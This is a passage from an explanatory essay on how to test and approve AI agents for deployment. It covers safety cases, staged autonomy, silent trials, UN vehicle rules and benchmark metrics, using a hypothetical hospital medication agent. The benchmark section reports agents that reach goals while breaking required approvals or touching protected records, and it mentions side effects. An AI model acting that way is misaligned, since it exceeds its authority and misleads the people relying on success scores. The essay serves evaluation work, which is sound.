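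The monitor can also stay the same when the model changes. Kekatos and colleagues point out that armed forces buy models from vendors who update them on their own schedule, so the buyer can control the connection between the model and its tools more easily than the model itself. After an update, the hospital wouldn't have to verify the dose limit again if the code, tools and records that the limit relies on were unchanged. But the hospital would have to repeat the recovery tests, because the new model might respond to a blocked order by leaving the patient untreated.

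## The case for a structured safety argument

Random samples, written scenarios and a verified dose limit each give the hospital evidence about one part of the ward agent's behaviour. The hospital still has to decide whether the agent may order potassium without a pharmacist's approval. It can't base that decision on a single combined score, because an agent could score 98% overall and still fail with every patient whose kidneys stop working during their stay.

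People who favour a *safety case* want the developer to make a written argument for release. The developer states a claim about a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. An independent reviewer then tries to refute the argument, for example by finding a hazard that the developer missed or evidence that doesn't support its claim. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades.

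### A safety case for the ward agent

Suppose the hospital wants the agent to work alone on one ward. The main claim might be that the agent can order potassium tablets on Ward 6 without approval for each order, at no greater risk to patients than when doctors place the orders.

The operating domain is adults whose latest kidney test is normal and who take no other drug that raises potassium. The agent can order only tablets, up to a daily maximum. The claim covers one version of the model, its instructions and its tools. These limits reduce what the developer has to show. For example, the developer doesn't have to show that the agent handles potassium injections safely if it can't order them.

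The developer and the ward's pharmacists then list the hazards. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Hazard | Smaller claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several orders add up to an overdose | The monitor blocks any order that would exceed the daily maximum | A proof of the monitor's code, and 400 test sequences without a miss | The monitor can't see tablets that a nurse records on paper |
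| The laboratory files a result under the wrong patient | The agent asks for a repeat test when a result doesn't fit the record | 300 written cases without a harmful order | Real mix-ups may be harder to spot |
| A patient's kidneys fail during the stay | The agent stops ordering and calls a doctor | 200 simulated patients whose kidney function falls | The simulation may not match the ward |
| Low potassium goes untreated | A doctor hears of every blocked or abandoned order within 30 minutes | Tests with blocked orders and a broken record server | Doctors may respond more slowly at night |

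The comparison with doctors needs its own evidence. Suppose pharmacists review 5,000 past decisions from within the domain without knowing who placed each order, and find 15 wrong orders from the agent and 24 from the doctors. That difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from about 21 fewer wrong orders by the agent than by the doctors to three more, so the agent is unlikely to be much worse. But the sample leaves out the situations that the agent's own orders would create, and the pharmacists may have misjudged some orders. The agent might also decide some cases differently on another run.

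The reviewer next checks the kidney tests. The simulated patients had a new kidney result every six hours, but Ward 6 tests kidneys once a day. The 200 passes are valid, but they don't show what the agent does after a patient's kidneys have failed and before the record is updated. Running the same simulation 2,000 more times wouldn't show this either. The developer could repeat the tests with daily results, or limit the domain to patients with a kidney result from the past six hours.

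The hardest claim to defend is that the list of hazards is complete. A reviewer can refute it by naming one missing hazard, such as a patient's family bringing in a salt substitute that contains potassium. The developer can address that hazard but can never prove that no others are missing.

For this reason, the case also states what would end the approval:

- an order above the daily maximum reaches a patient, or the agent places an order outside its domain;
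- someone changes the model, instructions, tools or record system, in which case the approval lapses until the developer has repeated the affected tests;
- pharmacists find four or more wrong orders in a random monthly sample of 200.

If the agent's error rate stays at 15 in 5,000, or 0.3%, the monthly check will raise a false alarm about once in 25 years. If the rate rises to 3%, the check has an 85% chance of detecting the increase in any one month. If the rate only doubles, to 0.6%, that chance is about 3%. A hospital that wants to detect smaller changes needs a larger sample.

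### The UN rules for automated driving

Makers of driverless cars may soon need a safety case to sell them in much of the world. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for systems that do all the driving within a stated operating domain, including those that can ask a person to take over. One, a UN Regulation, binds the places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, which recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The other, a Global Technical Regulation, is a template that countries such as the United States and China can write into national law. A country that finds it can't do so has to tell the forum why, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

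UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, so the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that it would enter into force about a month after the vote.

Under both texts, the manufacturer has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Part of the evidence concerns the company's *safety management system*, the procedures by which it finds hazards, assigns people to deal with them and checks the results, from development until the cars leave service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes periodic internal and external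 audits of these procedures. An audit can reveal problems that driving tests can't, such as a company ignoring its test drivers' warnings.

*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) notes that regulators don't accept any one method as sufficient, so the safety case draws on simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. Simulated results count only if the manufacturer can show that its tools are credible and that it understands their limits. In practice, according to Op den Camp and de Gelder, the manufacturer has to document how it validated its scenario database, its method of sampling from that database, the dummies and measuring equipment used on the track, and its models of sensors, vehicles and people.

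Where the law requires approval before sale, as in the EU, an authority reviews the safety case and can demand more tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises proposals for the official guidance. One would let the assessor base its own test scenarios on the claims in the safety case and include conditions at the edge of the operating domain or outside it. Another would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of each collision during testing and, if the driving system contributed, to show before approval how it had dealt with the cause.

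After release, the manufacturer must record safety data, investigate serious events, report them to the authorities and use them to update its list of hazards. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants these reports to include the miles driven, since a crash count means little without them. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Cars in a fleet often run the same software, so one faulty update could affect thousands of them on the same day.

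### Why the drafters set few pass marks

In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The quotation is from the official session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Pass marks suit some requirements better than others, as an older UN regulation for lane-keeping systems shows. Op den Camp and de Gelder point out that it specifies a following distance, so a tester can run many cases and mark each as a pass or a fail. It also forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To test that, someone first has to work out which collisions a careful driver could foresee and avoid, and defend the answer with data. Another clause requires the car to aim for steady movement within its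 lane to avoid confusing other road users, but gives no measure of steadiness, so the manufacturer can only describe how the car behaves and let the authority make spot checks.

The new rules cover a much wider range of vehicles and operating domains. A braking test that suits a motorway system may reveal little about a shuttle that never exceeds 15 miles an hour. The Global Technical Regulation also has to be usable in the EU and in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Developers could also train their cars to pass any fixed, published set of tests.

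However, "a competent and careful human driver" can mean different things. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a guidance proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea, and no approach would count as better than the others. One manufacturer could compare its cars with crash statistics and another with a model of a driver's reactions, and they might reach different conclusions about the same car. Consumer Reports argues that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria that a regulator can check.

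Such criteria are still at an early stage. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a method in which expert assessors rate human drivers, and researchers turn the ratings into acceptable ranges for measures such as the distance to the car in front. The only proof of concept so far covers following another car on a motorway. Until more criteria exist, each approval authority has to use its own judgement. Since countries under the UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals, the most lenient authority could set the standard for all of them.

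### How nine practitioners decide they have enough evidence

In interviews that Song and colleagues published in July 2026, nine testing specialists at autonomous-driving companies described how they make this judgement now. They plan their tests around the function, its requirements, its operating domain, the data they have and what each test environment can show. Parking and motorway driving, for example, need different scenarios and measures of success. One specialist starts from the objective and asks what evidence it requires, as someone writing a safety case would. Eight of the nine described combining evidence from several test environments.

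They have no common rule for when to stop testing. One judges results against requirements the team set before testing began. Others look at performance and coverage, and two rely partly on experience when the boundary is unclear. Two said time and resources also affect how much they test. One described releasing the system in phases with mileage targets, and another said it was hard to know how much road driving is enough. A third treats certification tests as a minimum and comparison with human drivers as a higher standard.

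Song and colleagues sort 13 problems that reduce confidence in the evidence under four headings: the choice of scenarios, the realism of tests, the difficulty of running tests and the decision that the tests are sufficient. Some failures appear only occasionally and are hard to reproduce, so engineers are left unsure whether they have fixed them. A model can also behave differently after engineers convert it to run on the car's computer, so earlier results may apply to a slightly different system. Logs can be hard to obtain from a car in another country.

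The specialists reported no generally effective solution for failures they can't reproduce, for deciding what level of safety is acceptable, or for arguing that a learned system is safe. One of them already builds formal safety arguments with goal structuring notation, a kind of diagram that links claims to evidence, but still finds "safe enough" difficult to define, partly because it involves ethical and legal judgement. This supports the view that no single test can settle whether a system is ready, but it also shows that a well-organised argument can leave open whether the system is safe enough.

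Nine interviews can't show how common these practices are. One person spoke for each company, seven of the nine came through the researchers' own contacts, and none was based in the United States, where some of the largest driverless fleets operate. The researchers didn't watch tests or inspect records, so the study can't show whether the companies test as carefully as their specialists described, or whether those that organise their evidence well have fewer crashes. Song and colleagues turned the findings into a six-stage process for building a safety argument, but nobody has yet evaluated it in a real project.

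### Thresholds before the test

European law on AI relies more on numbers. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit each system's purpose, then test the system against them before release. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

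For the ward agent, the developer might have to commit to "at most 20 wrong orders in 5,000" before running the test. The developer chooses this threshold, since the law doesn't set one, and for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, it also checks its own compliance. Article 9 requires a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, but not an explicit argument from the test results to that judgement. The UN rules require that argument but set few numerical thresholds. A developer can combine the two approaches by writing thresholds into the safety case before testing starts.

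AI researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 helped to develop a broader principle for agents, called *validated deployment*. The organisation that uses an agent sets release criteria that match the agent's autonomy and abilities and the sensitivity of its work. Independent evaluators then check the agent in realistic, changing environments. The criteria also cover updates and withdrawal, so approval is never final. The principle is similar to the ward agent's safety case, but it is voluntary and contains no thresholds.

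### When the decision comes first

A developer who has already decided to release an agent can write a safety case to justify the decision. The developer chooses the claim and the evidence, and knows which conclusion the company wants. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough.

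In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway, and the independent adviser had approved the work without properly reading the reports.

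Supporters of safety cases reply that thresholds are harder to move when the developer sets them beforehand. If the limit is 20 wrong orders and the agent makes 23, a team under pressure may decide that three of them were harmless, but with the limit on record, it has to explain that decision to the reviewer. A team that has seen early results can still choose a limit it knows the agent will meet, so the safety case should also justify the limit, for instance by comparing it with the doctors' own error rate.

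The case should also record the evidence against release. If a borderline agent has an even chance of passing each trial, a team that runs four trials and reports only the best has a 94% chance of reporting a pass. The reviewer needs to see every trial, including any the team abandoned, along with unresolved doubts and objections from staff. The proposed UN guidance on test collisions would apply this principle to one kind of evidence by requiring the manufacturer to explain each collision before approval.

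Independent review helps only if the reviewer has the time, access and authority to find problems. Consumer Reports suggests that a government agency or outside experts could do the review. The reviewer should be able to run new tests and refuse approval, and shouldn't depend on the developer for its next contract. The hospital also needs a way to check the reviewer, as the Nimrod adviser's failure shows. It could plant ten known errors in a copy of the safety case, such as a missing hazard or a test on the wrong version of the model, and count how many the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds only five has probably missed some real errors too.

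## The case for granting autonomy in stages

The ward agent's safety case relies on the claim that a doctor will hear about every blocked order within 30 minutes. The developer can test before release whether the message is sent, but can find out only on a working ward whether a tired doctor reads it at four in the morning, or whether nurses still question an unusual dose after the agent has been right for six months.

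Effects like these depend on how people respond to a working agent, so some researchers want the last tests to take place in real use, with the agent gaining authority as evidence accumulates. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends validating medical agents on past records from elsewhere, testing them silently on live cases, running controlled studies of how they fit into clinical work, and monitoring them after release. For the ward agent, the live part could have five stages.

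| Stage | Who places the order | What the hospital can learn for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow test | Doctors, who never see the agent's choice | Whether live data arrive complete and on time, and where the agent and the doctors disagree |
| Advice | Doctors, who see the agent's suggestion | How the suggestion changes their decisions |
| Action after approval | The agent, once a pharmacist confirms | Whether the orders work in the pharmacy, and how patients respond |
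| Action under supervision | The agent, at once, while a pharmacist watches and can cancel | Whether a person notices a bad order in time |
| Limited autonomy | The agent alone, within fixed limits | How the agent copes with the results of its own unchecked decisions |

### Silent trials

In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe a shadow test, or silent trial, as running the system where the hospital intends to use it, without the developers changing it during the test.

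Testing on live data can expose faults that don't show up in past records. For example, a record may show a potassium result at 6 a.m., when a nurse drew the blood, though the laboratory didn't report it until 9 a.m. An agent that makes good 7 a.m. decisions in tests on past records may be using a result that nobody had at 7 a.m. Campanella and colleagues also list cases that the software fails to find, jobs that crash and answers that arrive too late to use.

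Silent evaluation is spreading. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that counted 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, reports that hospitals still have no standard way to run them. It cites a 2026 study by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance and wide differences in terminology and reporting.

*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-month silent trial of HemaGuide, an agent that uses a language model to recommend treatments for blood cancers. A tumour board, a panel of specialists, decided each case without seeing the agent's recommendation. The recommendation matched the board's decision in 53 of 64 consecutive, unselected cases, or 82.8%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 90%.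 On 555 cases from a second hospital, the agent had matched the specialists' decisions 81.8% of the time.

The trial can't show whether the agent or the board was right in the 11 cases where they disagreed. The patients presumably received the treatment the board chose, so nobody knows how they would have done on the agent's. The agent and the board may also have made the same mistake in some of the 53 cases where they agreed.

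Researchers can check a model's predictions without anyone acting on them, but they can't observe the outcome of an action that nobody carried out. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted how long children would stay in hospital. The model ran silently for six months on 1,052 admissions. Since the staff never saw its predictions, these couldn't affect how long a child stayed, and the researchers could check each one against the actual length of stay.

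Silent trials also leave out clinicians' reactions. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team hid an AI system's findings from radiologists, and later used the results to adjust the system's settings and prepare a safety case. Hiding the findings removed any risk of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it, but also prevented the trial from measuring how strong that tendency would be. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that, for the same reason, a silent trial can't directly show whether a system reduces doctors' workload.

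### Estimating the results of decisions nobody made

Past decisions contain some information about the missing outcomes, because doctors don't all treat similar patients alike. *AI as an intervention* recommends using this information for *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a new policy's results from decisions that people or programs made under an old one. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

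The simplest version gives more weight to records in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would have done. For n patients, the importance-weighted estimate of the new policy's average result is

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) / n,

where Rᵢ is the result for patient i, such as 1 for a normal potassium level at discharge and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is a product over all the decisions in that patient's record:

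wᵢ = ∏ₜ [π_new(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) / π_old(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)].

Here aᵢₜ is the action the patient received at step t, sᵢₜ is the situation at that step, and π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the two policies would choose that action.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with slightly low potassium and one decision each, doctors gave tablets to 80 and waited with 20. The agent would always wait. Each patient who got tablets has a weight of 0/0.8 = 0, and each patient who waited has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. If 15 of the 20 who waited recovered, the estimated recovery rate under the agent is 5 × 15/100, or 75%.

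Estimating an agent's performance by weighting past records works less well for a long series of decisions. Suppose each patient needs ten decisions with two options each, and doctors choose each option with probability one-half, independently at each step. Only (1/2)¹⁰ of the records, or one in 1,024, would match the agent's policy throughout. A hospital with 10,000 records would have about ten usable ones. Each would have a weight of 1,024, so a single bad outcome could move the estimate by about ten percentage points.

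If doctors and the agent agree on 90% of decisions, about 35% of the records follow the agent throughout. Analysts who reweight the records can cap the largest weights or fill gaps with a model that predicts outcomes, but capping biases the estimate and the model may be wrong. Reweighting can't estimate the effect of a dose that doctors never gave, because no record includes that dose.

The estimate also assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Doctors may have waited only with patients who looked well, and nobody records how a patient looked. Those patients would probably have recovered anyway, so the 75% would make waiting look safer than it is. Off-policy evaluation is therefore better for rejecting a clearly bad agent, or for evaluating short sequences of decisions where the probability of each past choice is known, than for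 approving a ward agent.

### When people see the advice

Once clinicians see the agent's suggestions, the hospital can measure their reactions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends that studies at this point examine automation bias, how often clinicians override the system, and how often the system declines to answer. It then recommends a randomised trial comparing AI-assisted prescribing with ordinary prescribing. Some patients in such a trial receive treatment that the system influenced, so the trial can reveal effects that a silent trial can't.

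Zoller and colleagues took a safer step in the same direction with a simulated practice study. Junior doctors who used HemaGuide agreed with the tumour board almost as often as senior doctors did. This is evidence that the advice can help, but doctors who know they are in a study may read the advice more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift.

Approval records are easy to misread. A pharmacist who approves 994 of the ward agent's 1,000 orders may be working with a very good agent, or may have stopped reading closely. The hospital can find out which by adding some wrong orders that the software will discard even if the pharmacist approves them. If the pharmacist catches 12 of 20 planted errors, and the six rejected orders were all real mistakes, the agent probably made about ten mistakes, of which about four reached patients. This assumes that the planted errors are as easy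 to spot as the real ones.

### Supervisors who stop watching

A supervisor who doesn't approve each action has a harder job, because nothing prompts them to check. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car's safety operator was watching a television show on her phone, according to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026).

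The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report traces the crash to the system's design as well as the operator's inattention. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. When it identified an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had added that delay to prevent needless emergency stops, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

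The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one the previous autumn, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that showed what operators were doing. A company that relies on an operator as a safeguard should test the operator as well as the car. It could measure how often operators look away and how quickly they respond to staged hazards on a closed track. These tests matter more as the software improves, because an operator who hasn't had to intervene for weeks has less reason to expect trouble.

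Crash counts from supervised driving can understate the risk of letthe car drive alone. If the operator brakes for a pedestrian, the log shows no crash, although the car might have hit someone without the operator. Testers can replay the moment in a simulator without the operator's action to estimate what the car would have done.

### Nuro's path to an empty driver's seat

Uber later returned to driverless taxis with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro. In October 2025, people were still driving the test cars, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). From January 2026, more than 100 cars drove themselves in San Francisco and Houston with a supervisor in the driver's seat, according to Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*. Uber employees began taking supervised rides in April.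 Faisal's *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (2026) reports that Nuro ran the cars without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas before doing so in public. Those tests included encounters with pedestrians and other drivers who ignored the right of way.

On 24 November 2026, the companies announced that they had begun testing on public roads with no one in the driver's seat. The tests started in only four cities south of San Francisco: Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. California's permit allows driverless tests in two counties at up to 45 miles an hour, according to Electrek. Employees are due to ride next, and the companies plan to open the service to the public in early 2027.

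When the companies gave the software more authority, they let it use that authority only in a smaller area. This is sensible, since failures are more dangerous without a supervisor and a smaller area presents fewer unfamiliar situations. But Kothari also reports that the driverless cars have newer hardware and software than the cars used in the supervised phase. Some of the earlier evidence is therefore about a different system, and the companies would need to show which results still apply.

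London's first robotaxi service is admitting the public before it removes the human supervisor. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September with a licensed driver in every car, who must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the journey. Britain had opened a permit scheme for driverless trials in May, but nobody in London had completed even its first stage by early September. The London service can reveal problems with passengers and pick-up points while a person can still take over. In the San Francisco area, the companies are removing the supervisor before they admit the public, so the first people to ride without one will be employees.

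### Moving forward and going back

Neither Maxwell nor Kothari reports what results the companies required before removing the supervisors. Without a stated requirement, a company can move an agent to the next stage just to meet a launch date.

A hospital could instead require a minimum success rate that allows for the size of the sample. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) uses the lower end of a 95% confidence range, known as the Wilson lower bound. If the agent got a share p of n decisions right, the bound is

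[p + z²/(2n) − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.645. Suppose the ward agent must show that at least 97% of its orders are right before it can act without approval. If pharmacists judge 99 of 100 orders right, the bound is 95.6% and the agent stays where it is. If they judge 495 of 500 right, the share is the same but the bound rises to 98.0%, so the agent can move on. The hospital should fix the number of orders beforehand. If it recalculates every evening and promotes the agent the first time the bound passes 97%, a lucky week is more likely to promote an agent that isn't good enough.

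Promotion should also require that no order in the sample could have caused serious harm, though a short trial without such an order doesn't prove the agent will never place one.

The hospital can grant the agent autonomy for some patients before others. The same study, which tested an agent on liver tumours, sorts cases into three tiers. The agent answers some cases after one run and others after five runs to check for consistency, and a clinician decides the rest. Thresholds that worked at one hospital can't be assumed to work at another, and according to the study, tests on past cases don't replace monitoring after launch. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) likewise call the lack of local evidence a major gap in how hospitals adopt AI.

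Going back should take less evidence than going forward, because a needless return to pharmacist approval costs some staff time and a late one may cost a life. Some examples for the ward agent, with invented numbers:

- One order that could have killed a patient sends the agent back to pharmacist approval the same day, before anyone knows the cause.
- A new model version starts again in a shadow test, even if the old version worked alone.
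- If pharmacists catch fewer than 18 of 20 planted errors, the agent doesn't move forward, and a second person checks its orders until they improve.
- If doctors take more than 30 minutes to respond to one in 20 alerts at night, the agent works alone only in the daytime.

The hospital also has to keep enough people who can do the work. If the pharmacists who used to check potassium orders have moved to another department, returning to human approval will leave patients waiting for their doses. *Agentic AI in medicine* recommends that developers prepare rollback plans and keep logs of the agent's actions, overrides and escalations.

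### Limits on trading programs

Financial firms can limit a new agent more precisely than a hospital can, because they can quantify the most they are willing to lose. Under the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. The firm must check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways and that it keeps working under market stress. A person chosen by senior management must authorise its release.

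The regulation then requires a controlled deployment. Before the algorithm starts, the firm must set limits on how many financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The firm chooses these limits itself, so a careless firm could set them too high to protect it.

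Knight Capital, an American trading firm, shows what can happen without a working limit. Its order router was a conventional program, not a learned agent, but it sent orders without approval for each one. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers on 27 July 2012, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. When the new function went live on 1 August, it reused a signal that activated an abandoned function on that server. The abandoned function kept sending orders without detecting that the router had already filled them.

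In 45 minutes, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while handling 212 small customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

Knight had installed the code in stages, but the new function wasn't running yet, so this gave no evidence of how it would behave. Knight needed to start using the function in stages, for example by trading one stock with a limit that halted the router automatically. When engineers tried to undo the release, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. A rollback also changes a live system, so a firm should rehearse it before release.

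### Testing on people who haven't agreed

Critics object that a staged release turns the public into test subjects. Patients can usually read a consent form and refuse to join a clinical trial. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* examined consent documents from 114 trials of AI and rated only three of the trials as high-risk. Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018, was never asked for her consent. Pedestrians in Palo Alto can't opt out of encountering driverless cars the way Uber's employees can opt out of riding in them.

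Supporters of road trials can reply that pedestrians don't consent to learner drivers either, and that a public authority decides for them by issuing licences. That argument holds only if companies respect the authority. Maxwell recalls that in December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without the required permits, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered them off the road about a week later.

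Supporters also argue that if the new system would prevent more crashes than it causes, delaying it leads to avoidable deaths. This is a good reason to run trials, but it can't show that a particular trial is acceptable, because the trial is meant to test whether the system is safer. The people at risk may not benefit, for instance if they never use a robotaxi. A permit can't replace their consent, but it can make the trial fairer by requiring the company to keep the added risk small, publish its results and compensate anyone it injures.

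Even silent trials raise a version of this problem. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, US hospitals can usually put them through a faster ethics review because the output doesn't affect care. But *Transforming sepsis management* points out that hiding the output makes informed consent harder, since some patients may be in a group whose doctors never see a potentially useful warning. The ward should therefore decide beforehand when staff will act on the hidden output. If the agent flags an order that could soon stop a patient's heart, someone should read the flag and act, even though intervening makes that case less useful to the trial.

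### Reversible actions and limited exposure

Live trials are easiest to justify when people can undo the agent's mistakes. Organisations can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. A payment agent's transfers could wait an hour before they leave the account, and the ward agent could schedule tablets for the next medication round rather than within five minutes. The delay helps only if someone or something checks the action before it takes effect.

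Where mistakes can't be undone, the organisation can limit how many happen before it notices. Suppose the ward agent may place 40 orders a day, and pharmacists review them all at the end of each week. If 3% of the orders are wrong, instead of the expected 0.3%, about eight wrong orders will reach patients before the first review. At 400 orders a day, about 84 would. The smaller trial also produces evidence more slowly, so the organisation has to choose between finding problems sooner and harming fewer people.

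Exposure limits have to cover all the systems that can fail together. If 100 hospitals use the same payment agent, each with a limit of $10,000 a day, a faulty update that reaches them all could cause a loss of $1 million in a day. The vendor should therefore update a few hospitals first and wait long enough for errors to appear before updating the rest.

Some harms are too large to risk in a live trial of any size. An agent that controls nuclear forces could start a war with one wrong decision, even in a trial limited to a single day. Months without a failure would be little evidence against a one-in-a-million chance of failure per day. People should keep making such decisions, and the agent should be tested only in simulation.

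For other systems, developers can test autonomy on a smaller part whose failure people can survive. A grid operator might let an agent run the electricity supply of one industrial site that the operator can disconnect from the network. That trial would reveal many ordinary mistakes while risking only a local blackout, but it would not reveal a fault that spreads only between connected regions.

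## Which measurements indicate whether decisions are safe

A hospital that gives an AI ward agent more autonomy once 97% of the agent's orders are right is relying on accuracy alone. Accuracy counts a tablet given an hour late and a fatal overdose equally, and it doesn't show whether the agent would make the same decision given the same patient again.

Developers who prefer a single success rate have practical reasons. Everyone understands it, it makes agents easy to compare, and a team can't pick the most flattering of a dozen figures after the test. Critics reply that a high average can hide inconsistency, broken rules and a few severe errors. Reid and colleagues write that in many contexts the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials matters most. The main candidates are these:

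| Measure | What testers count on the ward |
|---|---|
| Task success | Cases in which the patient gets the right treatment |
| Consistency | Cases that the agent gets right in every one of several runs |
| Rule violations | Orders that exceed a dose limit, skip an approval or change the wrong record |
| Severity-weighted loss | Errors, each multiplied by the harm it could do |
| Near misses | Dangerous orders that a safeguard or luck stopped |
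| Human interventions | Orders that a pharmacist cancels or changes |
| Recovery | Errors that the agent repairs before they do harm |
| Correct refusal or referral | Cases that the agent rightly declines or passes to a doctor |

### Reaching the goal and keeping the rules

Suppose a company's account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent pays a $60 fee, and later refunds bring the balance back above $20. A tester who checks only the closing balance will pass the agent, even though the account was empty until the refunds arrived.

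*BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is designed to catch such cases, with 50 tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. The agent works in a simulated business with 789 documents, some out of date, and 601 tools. Another language model plays the customer. A run is a *strict success* only if the agent reaches the goal, leaves protected records alone, and meets every requirement along the way, such as getting approval before a transfer.

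| Model | Goal reached | Strict success | Strict success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% | One run only |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.0% | 43.3% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% | 10.0% |

Counting only whether a model reached the goal would have overstated the performance of the weaker models most. Qwen3.8-27B broke a requirement in 14 of the 63 runs in which it reached the goal, and GPT-6 Sol in 5 of 97. Most failures by the two strongest models were failures to reach the goal. Missing the goal may be harmless if the agent tells someone, but costly if a payment deadline passes unnoticed.

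Success rates are also hard to compare. Claude Opus 5 ran each task only once, so its 95% interval is wide, about 50% to 76%, and its lead over GPT-6 Sol is weak evidence that it performs better. Scores depend on the test conditions too. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's strict success rose from 43.3% to 70.0% when it received all the customer's information at the start instead of having to ask for it. When Zhao and colleagues counted only runs that used at most twice as many tool calls as a reference solution, its score fell to 26.7%. If two companies test their own agents with different budgets and simulated customers, their success rates may measure different things.

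A count of rule violations shows whether an agent stays within its authority, but an agent that achieves nothing can score well on it. The small model Qwen3.5-9B reached no goals in 150 runs but left protected records alone in 89% of them. The count also covers only written rules. *Thinkingbox*, a benchmark introduced in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), also checks for side effects. For example, an agent that enrols an employee in a course fails if it enrols them twice, and one that grants access to a system fails if it changes unrelated records.

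### Consistency over repeated runs

Programmers who test code-writing models often use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits a programmer who can run ten drafts of a function and keep one that works, but not a hospital choosing a patient's dose, where the first attempt has to be right. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced *pass^k* in *τ-bench*. It is the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks.

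If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

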